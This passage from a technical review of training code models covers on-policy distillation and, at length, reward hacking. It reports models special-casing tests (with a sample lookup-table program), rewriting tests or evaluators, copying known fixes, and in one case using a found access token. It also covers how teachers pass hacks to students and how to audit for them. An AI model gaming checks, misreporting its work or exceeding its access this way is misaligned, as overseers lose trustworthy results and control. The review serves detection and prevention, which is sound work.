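The finding also may not extend beyond the open models and fairly modest training runs used in the experiments. Raising the number of rollouts from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale training could eventually improve a model beyond its starting point at large k.

Nemotron-Cascade's results are consistent with their account but don't confirm it. Imitation taught the student its teacher's methods, the preference stage trained it to finish its answers, and the test-reward stage used problems that the teacher had solved at least once in eight tries. But the LiveCodeBench scores are averages of single attempts, so they don't show whether the student can now solve problems that were beyond it after imitation. To find out, a trainer would have to give the student hundreds of attempts per problem, both after imitation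 and at the end of training, and check the rare successes by hand. Testing the teacher the same way would show whether the student had surpassed it in ability or only in consistency.

### Keeping the teacher during reinforcement learning

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each point. Training reduces KL(p‖q), which measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's probabilities q on the student's text. Because the student trains on text it wrote, this removes the mismatch in ordinary imitation between the text a student learns from and the text it produces. It also gives feedback on every token, while a test reward gives one number for a whole program. But KL(p‖q) is zero only when the student and teacher agree, so the student is still trained to match the teacher.

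Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, accept that much of the gain from reinforcement learning under practical budgets is sharpening, and try to combine its reward with a teacher's guidance. For a token a, let d(a) = q(a) − p(a) be the teacher's probability minus the student's. The guidance for that token is

$$A^d(a) = d(a) - \sum_v p(v)\,d(v)$$

which is positive if the teacher favours the token more than it favours the alternatives that the student was considering. They subtract the average of this quantity over the response, multiply it by a fixed weight and add it to the ordinary advantage. Because of the subtraction, the guidance sums to zero over a response. The checker decides how much credit the response gets, and the teacher only decides which tokens get more of it.

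The experiments used three mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter teacher and two smaller students. In another variant, the teacher also trains on the student's attempts.

| Training method | 1.7B student, average | 1.7B student, pass@8 | 4B student, average | 4B student, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 31.9% | 21.3% | 43.9% |
| On-policy distillation | 27.5% | 41.3% | 34.6% | 49.2% |
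| GRPO | 27.5% | 40.4% | 35.8% | 48.0% |
| GRPO with guidance | 29.9% | 44.8% | 37.6% | 51.9% |
| GRPO with an adapting teacher | 31.1% | 44.3% | 38.6% | 53.0% |
| *Teacher* | *44.0%* | *59.3%* | *44.0%* | *59.3%* |

Combining the two signals beat using either alone, and it helped with eight attempts as well as with one. All the students stayed below their teacher, including those trained by GRPO without it. Removing the teacher from the objective allows a student to surpass it but doesn't ensure that it will, and this student lacked the starting ability and perhaps the training time. For code, the method would keep one weakness of the test reward. When a wrong program passes the tests, the teacher can shift credit between the program's tokens but can't make its positive advantage negative.

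In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, NVIDIA's next model, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation for another purpose. They noticed that training on one kind of task sometimes lowered scores on another, so they kept the best checkpoint for each domain and used these earlier versions of the student as its teachers. The finished model can be better overall than any single checkpoint, even if it only matches each one in its own domain, which was the aim of pooling teachers.

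The model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. It scores 87.2 on LiveCodeBench v6, up from 74.6 for the 14B student. The base model, the imitation data and the sequence of stages also changed, so the rise can't be credited to any one of them. Yang and colleagues also added a repair stage that does execute the student's code. The model resolves 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified, but with an agent that edits and runs code over many steps, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier 43.1%. Their main results compare the model with three others, but not with DeepSeek-V3.2, which generated part of its mathematics training data.

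## Recognising overfitting, special-casing and test tampering

A wrong program can pass its tests because it contains a mistake that no test covers, because the code special-cases the tests, or because the student model has tampered with them. The reward is the same in each case, so to tell these failures apart, a trainer needs tests the student has never seen, the code, and a record of what the student did while writing it.

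The three MBPP tests for `remove_Occ` accept the one-line program that removes every occurrence of a character instead of the first and last. They also accept this one:

```python
def remove_Occ(s, c):
    answers = {("hello", "l"): "heo", ("abcda", "a"): "bcd", ("PHP", "P"): "H"}
    return answers.get((s, c), s)
```

It looks up the three tested inputs in a table and returns any other string unchanged. Two more inputs separate the programs:

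| Program | Three MBPP tests | "noon", "n" | "hellolloll", "l" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | "oo" | "helollol" |
| Removes every occurrence (overfitted) | pass | "oo" | "heoo", wrong |
| Looks up the answers (special-cased) | pass | "noon", wrong | "hellolloll", wrong |

An overfitted program fails only where the tests had a gap, while a special-cased program fails almost everywhere outside those tests. A program that fails two of fifty hidden tests has therefore probably overfitted, and one that fails 48 is worth inspecting for special-casing.

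### Overfitting in automated program repair

Researchers met this problem in automated program repair before language models wrote much code. A repair tool searches for a patch that makes a faulty program pass its tests. In early evaluations, researchers scored patches with those same tests, so correct and overfitted patches got the same score.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used one test suite to guide the repair of a program and another to judge the result. The programs were written in C by students in an introductory course. Each assignment came with two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool to reach every branch of a correct solution.

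The tools overfitted. On programs that already passed most of their tests, they were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Smith and colleagues also found that novice programmers overfitted, and that the tools did no worse than the novices. Overfitting therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning or any intention to cheat, since a programmer can overfit just by stopping as soon as the tests pass.

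A drop in score on hidden tests suggests overfitting, although overly strict tests can also cause one. Overfitting can also occur without a drop if the same person or model wrote both the visible and hidden tests, because the two suites may share a gap. This is why it mattered that the two suites in the repair study were independent.

### Special-casing and copied constants

A student model can special-case tests only if it has some information about them. Often it has access to the tests themselves, or the task description includes examples that reappear as tests. The small model in *Dr. Boot* that wrote one if-statement per test had access to all three. Feedback can also leak information about hidden tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a model trained by reinforcement learning, describes a training environment that returned the name and result of each hidden test after every failed submission.

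The usual sign of special-casing is a constant in the program that matches a value in a test. A trainer can search each program for the inputs and expected outputs of the visible tests, ignore common values such as 0 and anything the task itself mentions, and check the remaining matches by hand. For example, on a task about database settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that checked whether four settings had exactly the values used in one test, including a database named "deprecatedoptiondbname". The code also counted how many times the test called it, so that it could return a different answer the second time.

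Special-casing is harder to spot inside a program that mostly works. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found that Google's Argon added hard-coded shortcuts for publicly known functions in MicroPython, a small version of Python, and that these shortcuts failed the hidden checks. On tasks that asked for programs to generate 3D designs, some agents submitted programs that returned stored copies of the public designs. These submissions scored little above the baseline.

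### Test tampering

A student can also interfere with the measurement. It may edit or delete a test, replace the program that runs the tests, or return an object that claims to equal anything. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, collects examples from OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Asked to write a fast numerical routine, o3 found the correct answer that the grader had already computed, disabled part of the timing, and returned that answer. On another task, it replaced the evaluator with a version that reported success every time.

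The simplest check is to compare the test files with the originals after the run. Developers have good reasons to update tests, so someone has to read the changes before calling them tampering. The check also misses interference that leaves the files alone, as in the numerical routine. Hidden tests may not help either, because an object whose equality check always returns true will pass them too if they use the same kind of comparison.

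### Tests that no correct program can pass

On ordinary tasks, it is hard to tell from a passing result how the model passed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the task. It contains two versions each of 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The *one-off* version changes a single expected value, for example from 2 to 3. The *conflicting* version keeps the correct test and adds another that expects a different result for the same input. A correct program must fail both versions, so any pass means the model violated the specification.

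The models could read and edit the tests and submit several times, with feedback after each failure. They were told to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful cheats into four methods: editing tests, redefining what "equal" means, recording earlier calls so that the same input can give different results, and special-casing. On the conflicting repair tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs. A trainer who only looks for edited test files would therefore catch most of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder but miss much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

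The rates also depended heavily on the set-up:

| Conflicting tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problems, loose instructions | over 85% | over 85% |
| Contest problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Repair tasks, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Repair tasks, with an option to stop and call for a person | 9% | 12% |

Hiding the tests brought cheating on the repair tasks close to zero, but the models then also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.

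These figures show how often a model cheats when no honest solution can pass the tests, not how often it cheats when one would. Real benchmarks can create the same situation, since OpenAI's audits found that they also contain tests that reject correct work. If a student can see such a test in training, only rollouts that tailor their code to the test earn a reward.

### How well automatic detectors work

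*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a language model judge and a check for edited test files on contest problems that were easy to cheat on. The judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. This result applies to deliberate cheating. Hidden tests remain the better check for overfitting, since a judge looking for attempts to cheat won't find one in an honest mistake.

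Judges do worse on larger projects. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on repair tasks. One task was to make Django, a web framework, stop using outdated names for two database settings. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when both the old and new names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this, with the explanation that it was preserving "backward compatibility". The judge accepted the explanation, although the code contradicted the task.

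METR compared two methods of detecting reward hacking on the same set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. Reading the runs with unusually high scores revealed three cases, and a language model that read the transcripts found four. Two of these cases were the same, so METR found five in total. If the methods were independent, the standard capture-recapture estimate would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases. This estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small, and the real total may be higher because both methods probably miss the subtlest cases.

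### Looking up the known fix

Some student models earn the reward by copying a correct solution. Tasks built from real software projects have a published solution, and a carelessly built environment may contain it, for instance in later commits in the project's repository. A copied fix passes hidden tests, needs no constants from the tests and leaves the test files unchanged, so the only sign of copying is in the record of what the student read and which commands it ran.

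Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models search for a fix even when there is none to find. Gui chose 20 tasks from a private collection, covering Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, attempted each task three times. Gui had removed later commits from the project history and blocked the network, and the agents could read files but not change them. The study therefore counts attempts to find a fix rather than successes.

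Gui sorted the attempts by how far they strayed from normal engineering: looking for newer versions of the project, searching the version-control system's internal storage for deleted work, and searching the rest of the machine. Nearly every model tried at least one of these. Every task drew attempts except correcting an e-mail address and adding a file-type label. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine of the last ten tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code was flagged on only one of those ten, a build problem where Gui considers it normal to inspect installed packages.

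Claude Opus 4.8 was also flagged only on that build problem, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the habit. An audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor, suggests otherwise. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. The two results are compatible if Opus 4.8 looks up an answer when one is easily available but rarely searches a sealed environment for one. They also come from different tasks and reviewers, so Gui's result is not enough to show that the habit has gone.

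Some of the disagreement in this area comes from differing definitions of cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* treats a fix that the model remembers from its training data as honest work, whereas *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) counts using one as cheating. Gui's most severe category also includes listing the software installed on the machine, which an agent might do for ordinary reasons on tasks other than the build problem.

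Gui believes models learned to search while training in environments that leaked the answer. The study trained no models, so it can't confirm this, but the *Avalon-M1* team found several such leaks in widely used sets of training tasks, including copies of projects whose history still contained the fix. After the team removed the later history, models fetched the project or its fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 audited sessions on one set (36%).

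### How often models do this on ordinary tasks

In METR's 2025 report, the rate of reward hacking varied widely between sets of tasks. An early version of o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, which implies about 30%, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually hacked the reward in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function. It also notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that it ran them with different software.

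On one RE-Bench task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When another version of the prompt said that the work would help scientists and had real consequences, o3 still planned a reward hack in 14 of 20 runs (95% Wilson interval 48% to 85%). However, strict instructions had a large effect on the contest problems in *ImpossibleBench*, so a prompt that works on one set of tasks may fail on another. When METR later asked o3 about one of its plans, o3 answered ten times out of ten that the plan did not follow the user's intention. The model could therefore recognise the problem when asked, but it may not have considered the question while working.

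Audits from late 2026 found low rates of attempts to exploit the grading on demanding work. For *OWE-Bench*, language models read all 2,912 trials by fourteen AI models, and people checked every case the language models reported. They found such attempts in 38 trials (1.3%), of which only eight earned any reward. Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%, which would be about 11 of the 38 trials if every model had the same number of trials.

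*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a similar audit by the developers of an open model, covering only the 500 attempts that passed on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A judge flagged 24 of them (4.8%), and counting those as failures lowered the model's score from 70.2% to 66.9%. Only two of the 24 involved manipulating the grader. In another four, the agent downloaded the benchmark's own solution. In one case, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found a GitHub access token on the machine and used it to download the answer.

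The 1.3% in *OWE-Bench* and the 4.8% in *K2-Horizon* aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of all trials and the second is a share of only those that passed. The 24 flagged passes in *K2-Horizon* are 3.4% of its 712 attempts.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public comparison of current models in December 2026. These are some of its reward-hacking rates, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists them:

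| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, while open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. All the rates come from 25 scenarios. A single attempt at each would give rates in multiples of 4%, so the 0.8% must average over repeated attempts or use some other partial score. The difference between 0.8% and 4.1% could come from one scenario on which Opus 5.5 nearly always cheats, but a single scenario could not explain the gap between either figure and 50%.

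Neither iAfrica nor ITHome, a Chinese technology site that also covered the launch, describes what happens in the scenarios. The scenarios may not involve unit tests, so the figures shouldn't be read as rates of special-casing. An older comparison, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The models' rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% to 13.9%, which suggests that measured rates depend on the scenarios as well as the model.

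### What developers report

NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers now describe efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking on coding tasks during training, and to reduce it in the models they release. Their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, are often hard to use as evidence about a test reward. Zhong and colleagues note that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 includes results on impossible tasks but doesn't disclose how Anthropic built or scored them. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as circumventing controls, in realistic browsing and office work. But a model could improve on that measure and still copy constants from a test.

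*K2-Horizon* gives the number of attempts, the definition of a violation and the method of detection, which make a developer's claim much easier to evaluate.

### Whether reinforcement learning teaches it

A student model does not necessarily learn to hack a test reward that can be hacked. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes how hard it was to produce this behaviour on purpose. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberate weakness in their graders, each with a hint in the problem description. It then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Over many variations of the method, the models learned to exploit the weaknesses very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

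Many of the "hacks" that EleutherAI recorded were genuine attempts at the problem that contained bugs but passed because the grader had too few tests. This is ordinary overfitting, and it is consistent with the MBPP experiment, in which a student kept its old mistakes but showed no sign of looking for new gaps in the tests. A trainer who measures hacking only as the difference between a weak grader's scores and a strong one's will count this overfitting together with deliberate exploitation of the tests.

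The choice of model may explain much of the result. EleutherAI next fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5% despite its similar ability. Nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey of noisy rewards used Qwen models, so those studies may understate how readily other student models learn to exploit a grader.

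*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained GPT-OSS 20B on coding tasks with exploitable rewards and found that earlier training in good character did not prevent reward hacking. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) trained agents on 256 software projects with GRPO and found that early hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. This is expected from the arithmetic of GRPO on tasks where correct programs are rare.

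*ImpossibleBench* found the opposite, with models cheating more on tasks whose original versions were easier. This is probably because difficulty has a different effect in each experiment. If a normal task is too hard for a model to solve, the model can earn the reward only by cheating. An impossible task can't be solved honestly at any difficulty, so added difficulty only makes it harder to understand the code well enough to cheat.

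### Whether it spreads to other conduct

A student that learns to cheat on tests could also become less trustworthy elsewhere. Anthropic tested this in an experiment published in November 2025. The researchers taught a model about reward hacks through synthetic documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked. Once more than 2% of its attempts were successful hacks, its scores rose on all six tests for wider misalignment. The scores did not rise in a comparison run that penalised hacking on the same tasks, so the coding tasks alone don't explain the change. The documents don't explain it either, because they had not raised the scores by themselves and the effect also appeared when a prompt replaced them.

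According to ITHome, Anthropic reported again in August 2026 that models which learn to cheat in training go on to misbehave in more serious ways. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* mentions research in which the company deliberately created a reward-seeking version of Claude.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* independently found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 and its smaller version on mild reward hacks made them more likely to commit harmful ones, and that the effect was stronger in the larger model. The tasks were all synthetic and similar in structure, so the models may partly have learned how to handle that kind of task. The experiments also trained models on deliberate hacks. A student rewarded for an honest mistake that the tests missed learns to write a wrong program rather than to cheat, and this may not generalise in the same way.

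## Checking whether the shortcuts came from the teacher

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* lists three ways a model can come to hack the reward on a task. It may have imitated examples of the hack, found the hack by chance during reinforcement learning, or learned to hack other tasks and generalized from them. Removing hacks from the teacher's solutions addresses the first cause but not the second, so a trainer needs to know which one produced the shortcuts.

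### How a shortcut passes from teacher to student

1. The teacher gets stuck on a hard task and writes a program that exploits a gap in the tests.
2. The trainer uses the same tests to choose which solutions to keep. The program passes and goes into the training set.
3. The student imitates it, along with thousands of honest solutions. Afterwards it may take the shortcut only rarely.
4. In reinforcement learning, the tests reward the shortcut each time it appears. If the other seven rollouts in a group fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65.

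The filter in step 2 can't remove shortcuts that its tests miss, and it can increase their share of the data. Suppose a teacher makes 100 attempts at hard tasks, of which 20 are correct, 5 are shortcuts that pass the tests and 75 fail. Filtering removes only the failures, so the share of shortcuts rises from 5% to 20%.

### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this route with an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 6, 83, 96 and 10 make 57 as 83 − 96/6 − 10. The model receives one Python file for its answer and another containing the test, and returns both, so it can edit either.

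The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes. The researchers separately checked the answer against the original numbers and target, but they used this check only for measurement and never showed it to the model. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the returned test but fails the separate check. For most programs, nobody can measure correctness this exactly.

The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote about 16,000 solutions. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed, and roughly 187 of these (1.2%) were hacks. Nobody had added the hacks deliberately. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it sometimes rewrote the test so that it always passed.

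The students were eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, without any imitation. Two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles. Those six then imitated the teacher's solutions before reinforcement learning.

After imitation, the students' hacking rates were close to zero. During reinforcement learning, the rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to 80–90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of the puzzles when it always chose the most probable token, and 85.0% when it sampled. On the puzzle above, it wrote that it had searched for a solution without finding one, and replaced the test. But Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked. About 1% contamination was therefore enough for some students to develop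 high hacking rates during reinforcement learning, but not for all.

In the most important control, the researchers removed every hack from the teacher's solutions and repeated the same training with Qwen2.5-7B as the student. The hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without hacking. This ties the hacking to the few teacher solutions that contained hacks rather than to imitation in general, though only for this one student.

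In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately mixed hacks into the training data for three 3-billion-parameter students. Each training set had 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks.

| Student | Hacking rate with 5% hacks | With 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80%, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

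Llama-3.2-3B had stayed below 20% after seeing about 187 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but it reached about 80% after 100 among 2,000. The share of hacks appears to matter more than their number. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on deliberately poisoned training data, where a fixed number of bad examples was enough in a dataset of any size. Qwen2.5-3B had hacked about 60% of the puzzles after reinforcement learning alone, so imitating a set that was 95% honest may have steered it away from a shortcut it would otherwise have found.

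The form of a hack can also hint at where it came from. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as its teacher had. Qwen2.5-3B, trained without a teacher, always changed the target instead. On the same puzzle, it replaced 57 with 175, a number it could reach. But these are different models, so the teacher may not be the only reason their hacks differed.

### How far the habit spread

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the students ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and LeetCode, with up to three visible tests each. Another model, GPT-5-nano, looked for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned a constant chosen to satisfy them. These are its results, as shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests:

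| Student | HumanEval, before any training | HumanEval, after both stages | LeetCode, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | not given | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B was at only 3% on HumanEval after imitation, so most of its increase came from reinforcement learning. On the puzzles, the students had learned to tamper with a test, but on HumanEval they special-cased instead, so they seem to have learned something more general than one trick. GPT-5-nano's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human annotators' labels.

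However, the HumanEval prompt was very similar to the puzzle prompt. The model was given the same two files, had to return both, and was told that it would be rewarded only if the test passed. The experiment therefore shows that the habit spreads to new problems in a familiar format, but it may spread less to tasks that look different. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also hacks without a teacher, so distillation alone can't explain its 41%.

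### How closely this resembles ordinary distillation

The contamination in *Countdown-Code* is realistic because a capable teacher produced it unprompted and it passed a common kind of filter. But the loophole was unusually wide, since most trainers can run a solution against their own copy of the tests, which would have caught every rewritten test. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the tests from the model would prevent this exploit, and they leave open whether other shortcuts would spread in the same way.

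Rewriting the test also works on every puzzle, so each success reinforces the same action. A program that mishandles an empty list passes only when the tests leave out empty lists. In the MBPP experiment described earlier, rewarding such mistakes did not make them more common. An inherited bug is therefore probably less likely to dominate a student's output than an inherited trick that works everywhere.

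Most other experiments train on far more hacks than a normal teacher would produce. School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset by Taylor and colleagues, has 1,073 tasks of 35 types, but only 100 involve coding, according to *It's Just a Small Weapon*. Taylor and colleagues report that training on hacks of harmless tasks leads to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mild hacks raised its rate of seriously harmful hacks from 28% to 78%. These studies show what a student can learn from concentrated examples, but not how many hacks in an otherwise honest dataset would have the same effect.

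*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary distillation, although its tasks are science questions rather than code. The teacher wrote its answers with access to the grading criteria. The student imitated these answers, then trained on scores from a language model judge that applied the same criteria. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the student's answers for describing their own correctness, length or compliance. One answer that claimed to be "at least 7000 words long" and to meet the criteria got full marks. When the judge was told to ignore such claims, the student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

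A second student learned from the same kind of teacher by on-policy distillation, and the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers. But on-policy distillation isn't always safer. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher that strongly favoured degenerate responses its student rarely wrote, and training made those responses more common. For code, Wang and colleagues' first student is a reason to be wary of solutions from a teacher that could see the tests.

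### Shortcuts that a perfect filter would miss

Removing every hacked solution from the training data may not prevent shortcuts. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini solved simple coding problems that each included one wrong test. A system prompt urged it to pass the tests even by special-casing, and it special-cased 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the same model on the remaining 146 without the system prompt. The model then special-cased more often than it had before fine-tuning.

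The probable cause is the reasoning that came with the code. One task asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to satisfy the test, but then wrote the correct function. In about a third of the retained solutions, the model said it intended to pass the tests. Training on the code without the reasoning would test this explanation. Several commenters suggested it, but the researchers had not done it. Training on the same data lowered the hacking rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started high, but training with the system prompt left in lowered them more. The researchers confirmed the effect only on these problems and a multiple-choice version of them.

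A teacher can also pass on cheating through data that contains no code. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a Qwen model's internal activations so that it cheated at a chess task, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Three students trained only on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of chess games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from unaltered or randomly altered models tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

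The students started from the same model as their teacher and learned from its token probabilities, not just its text. When the researchers tried to pass on a different skill, counting letters, to a student from another model family, nothing transferred. This route is therefore unlikely to explain shortcuts in a Qwen student trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. It is more plausible when a developer uses one version of a model to teach another, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron-Cascade 2. Transfer also depends on the distillation method. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that students trained on sampled text inherited little of a teacher's hidden tendency to refuse when a trigger appeared, while students trained on its probabilities could inherit much more.

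### A before-and-after check

To find out whether a student inherited its shortcuts, a trainer can compare it with a second student that never saw them.

**An audit of the teacher's accepted solutions** should run each one with the original test files restored, in a separate process that the solution can't interfere with, and on inputs that were not in the original tests. The new inputs are essential. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) built a strict evaluator that blocked three kinds of tampering but reused the original inputs, and some programs that had hard-coded the test cases still passed. Reading a sample is useful but can't replace running every solution. If 1.2% of solutions are hacks, a random sample of 200 has a 9% chance of containing none.

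**A clean training set** should have a verified solution in place of each flagged one, for the same task. Deleting the flagged solutions instead would remove mostly hard tasks, so the two students would practise different tasks. To compare teachers, *Imprinting* (2026) similarly keeps only questions that every teacher answered correctly, so that all the students train on the same ones. The reasoning in the clean set needs checking as well as the code.

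This check involves training both students from the same base model with identical settings, then measuring their cheating rates after imitation and again after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues count a program as a hack only if it contains a known exploit, passes the weak evaluator and fails the strict one. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a simpler test that doesn't require a list of exploits. It counts a response as a hack if it earns the reward while the loophole exists and loses it when the loophole is closed. Code with an ordinary bug can also meet this second definition if the loophole is a missing test case, so someone still has to read the code.

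| After imitation, original solutions | After reinforcement learning, original solutions | After reinforcement learning, clean solutions | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | High | Near zero | The teacher's shortcuts, amplified by the reward |
| High | High | Near zero | The teacher's shortcuts, already learned by imitation |
| Near zero | High | High | The base model, the reward itself, or something the audit missed |

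The shortcuts may have come from the teacher even if the student rarely takes them after imitation. A shortcut that the student takes 0.5% of the time appears about once in a training step with 32 tasks and eight rollouts each, which may be enough for training to reinforce it. Finding no shortcuts in 200 test rollouts would not rule out that rate, because the 95% Wilson interval extends to 1.9%. The first measurement therefore needs at least a thousand rollouts, mainly on hard tasks.

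Two more runs help interpret the last row of the table. One skips imitation, as in *Countdown-Code*, and shows whether the base model finds the shortcut by itself. The other trains on tasks without the loophole, a baseline that *Steering RL training* uses, and shows how many hacks the detector reports when there is nothing to exploit. Each run should have several random seeds, because in another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, three students trained the same way picked up a hidden habit at rates from 15.0% to 38.8%.

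If the original and the clean student both hack, that doesn't prove that the reward alone taught them to. Hu and colleagues trained four open models on synthetic documents about testing software and then on contest problems, and all four learned to tamper with the tests. A base model may have been trained on similar documents before a teacher was involved.

### What comparisons between models can show

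Published hacking rates can't replace this check. Gray Swan's comparison doesn't show which models learned from which, and a high rate could equally come from a model's own reinforcement learning. The poor results of several open models might suggest that they copied the habit from stronger models, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also had rates above 50%.

Model rankings also change with the test. Hu and colleagues showed models ten passing programs from an agent that had learned to hack, then asked them to solve other problems. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the hack in 84.9% of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, while most open models stayed close to zero. The researchers note that a model may have a low rate because it couldn't recognise or reproduce the exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), the open models Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5 read a hidden answer file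 in every run when it was easy to find and in none when it was even slightly harder to find.

Differences within one company can be just as large. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* also tested models without any fine-tuning, on tasks where hacking required causing serious harm and evading oversight. OpenAI's o4-mini, the teacher in *Countdown-Code*, hacked more than half of these tasks, while GPT-5 hacked fewer than 10%. Readers of a table therefore need to know which model taught a student, not just which company made it.

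Teacher-student pairs with a documented history are more informative. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares SWE-agent-LM-32B with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on SWE-bench Verified and finds that the student inherited the teacher's full set of action types. The study did not measure cheating. SWE-agent-LM-32B would be a good candidate for the check above because its teacher special-cased the database test described earlier.

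## Making the test reward harder to satisfy wrongly

Even a student that learned only from clean solutions will earn rewards for wrong programs if the tests accept them. The tests are the first thing to fix, because only better tests catch honest mistakes. Keeping the tests out of the student's reach prevents special-casing and tampering, and changes to the training can discourage whatever cheating remains. (Qualities that no test can express, such as readability, need a different kind of reward.)

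### Tests written against faulty programs

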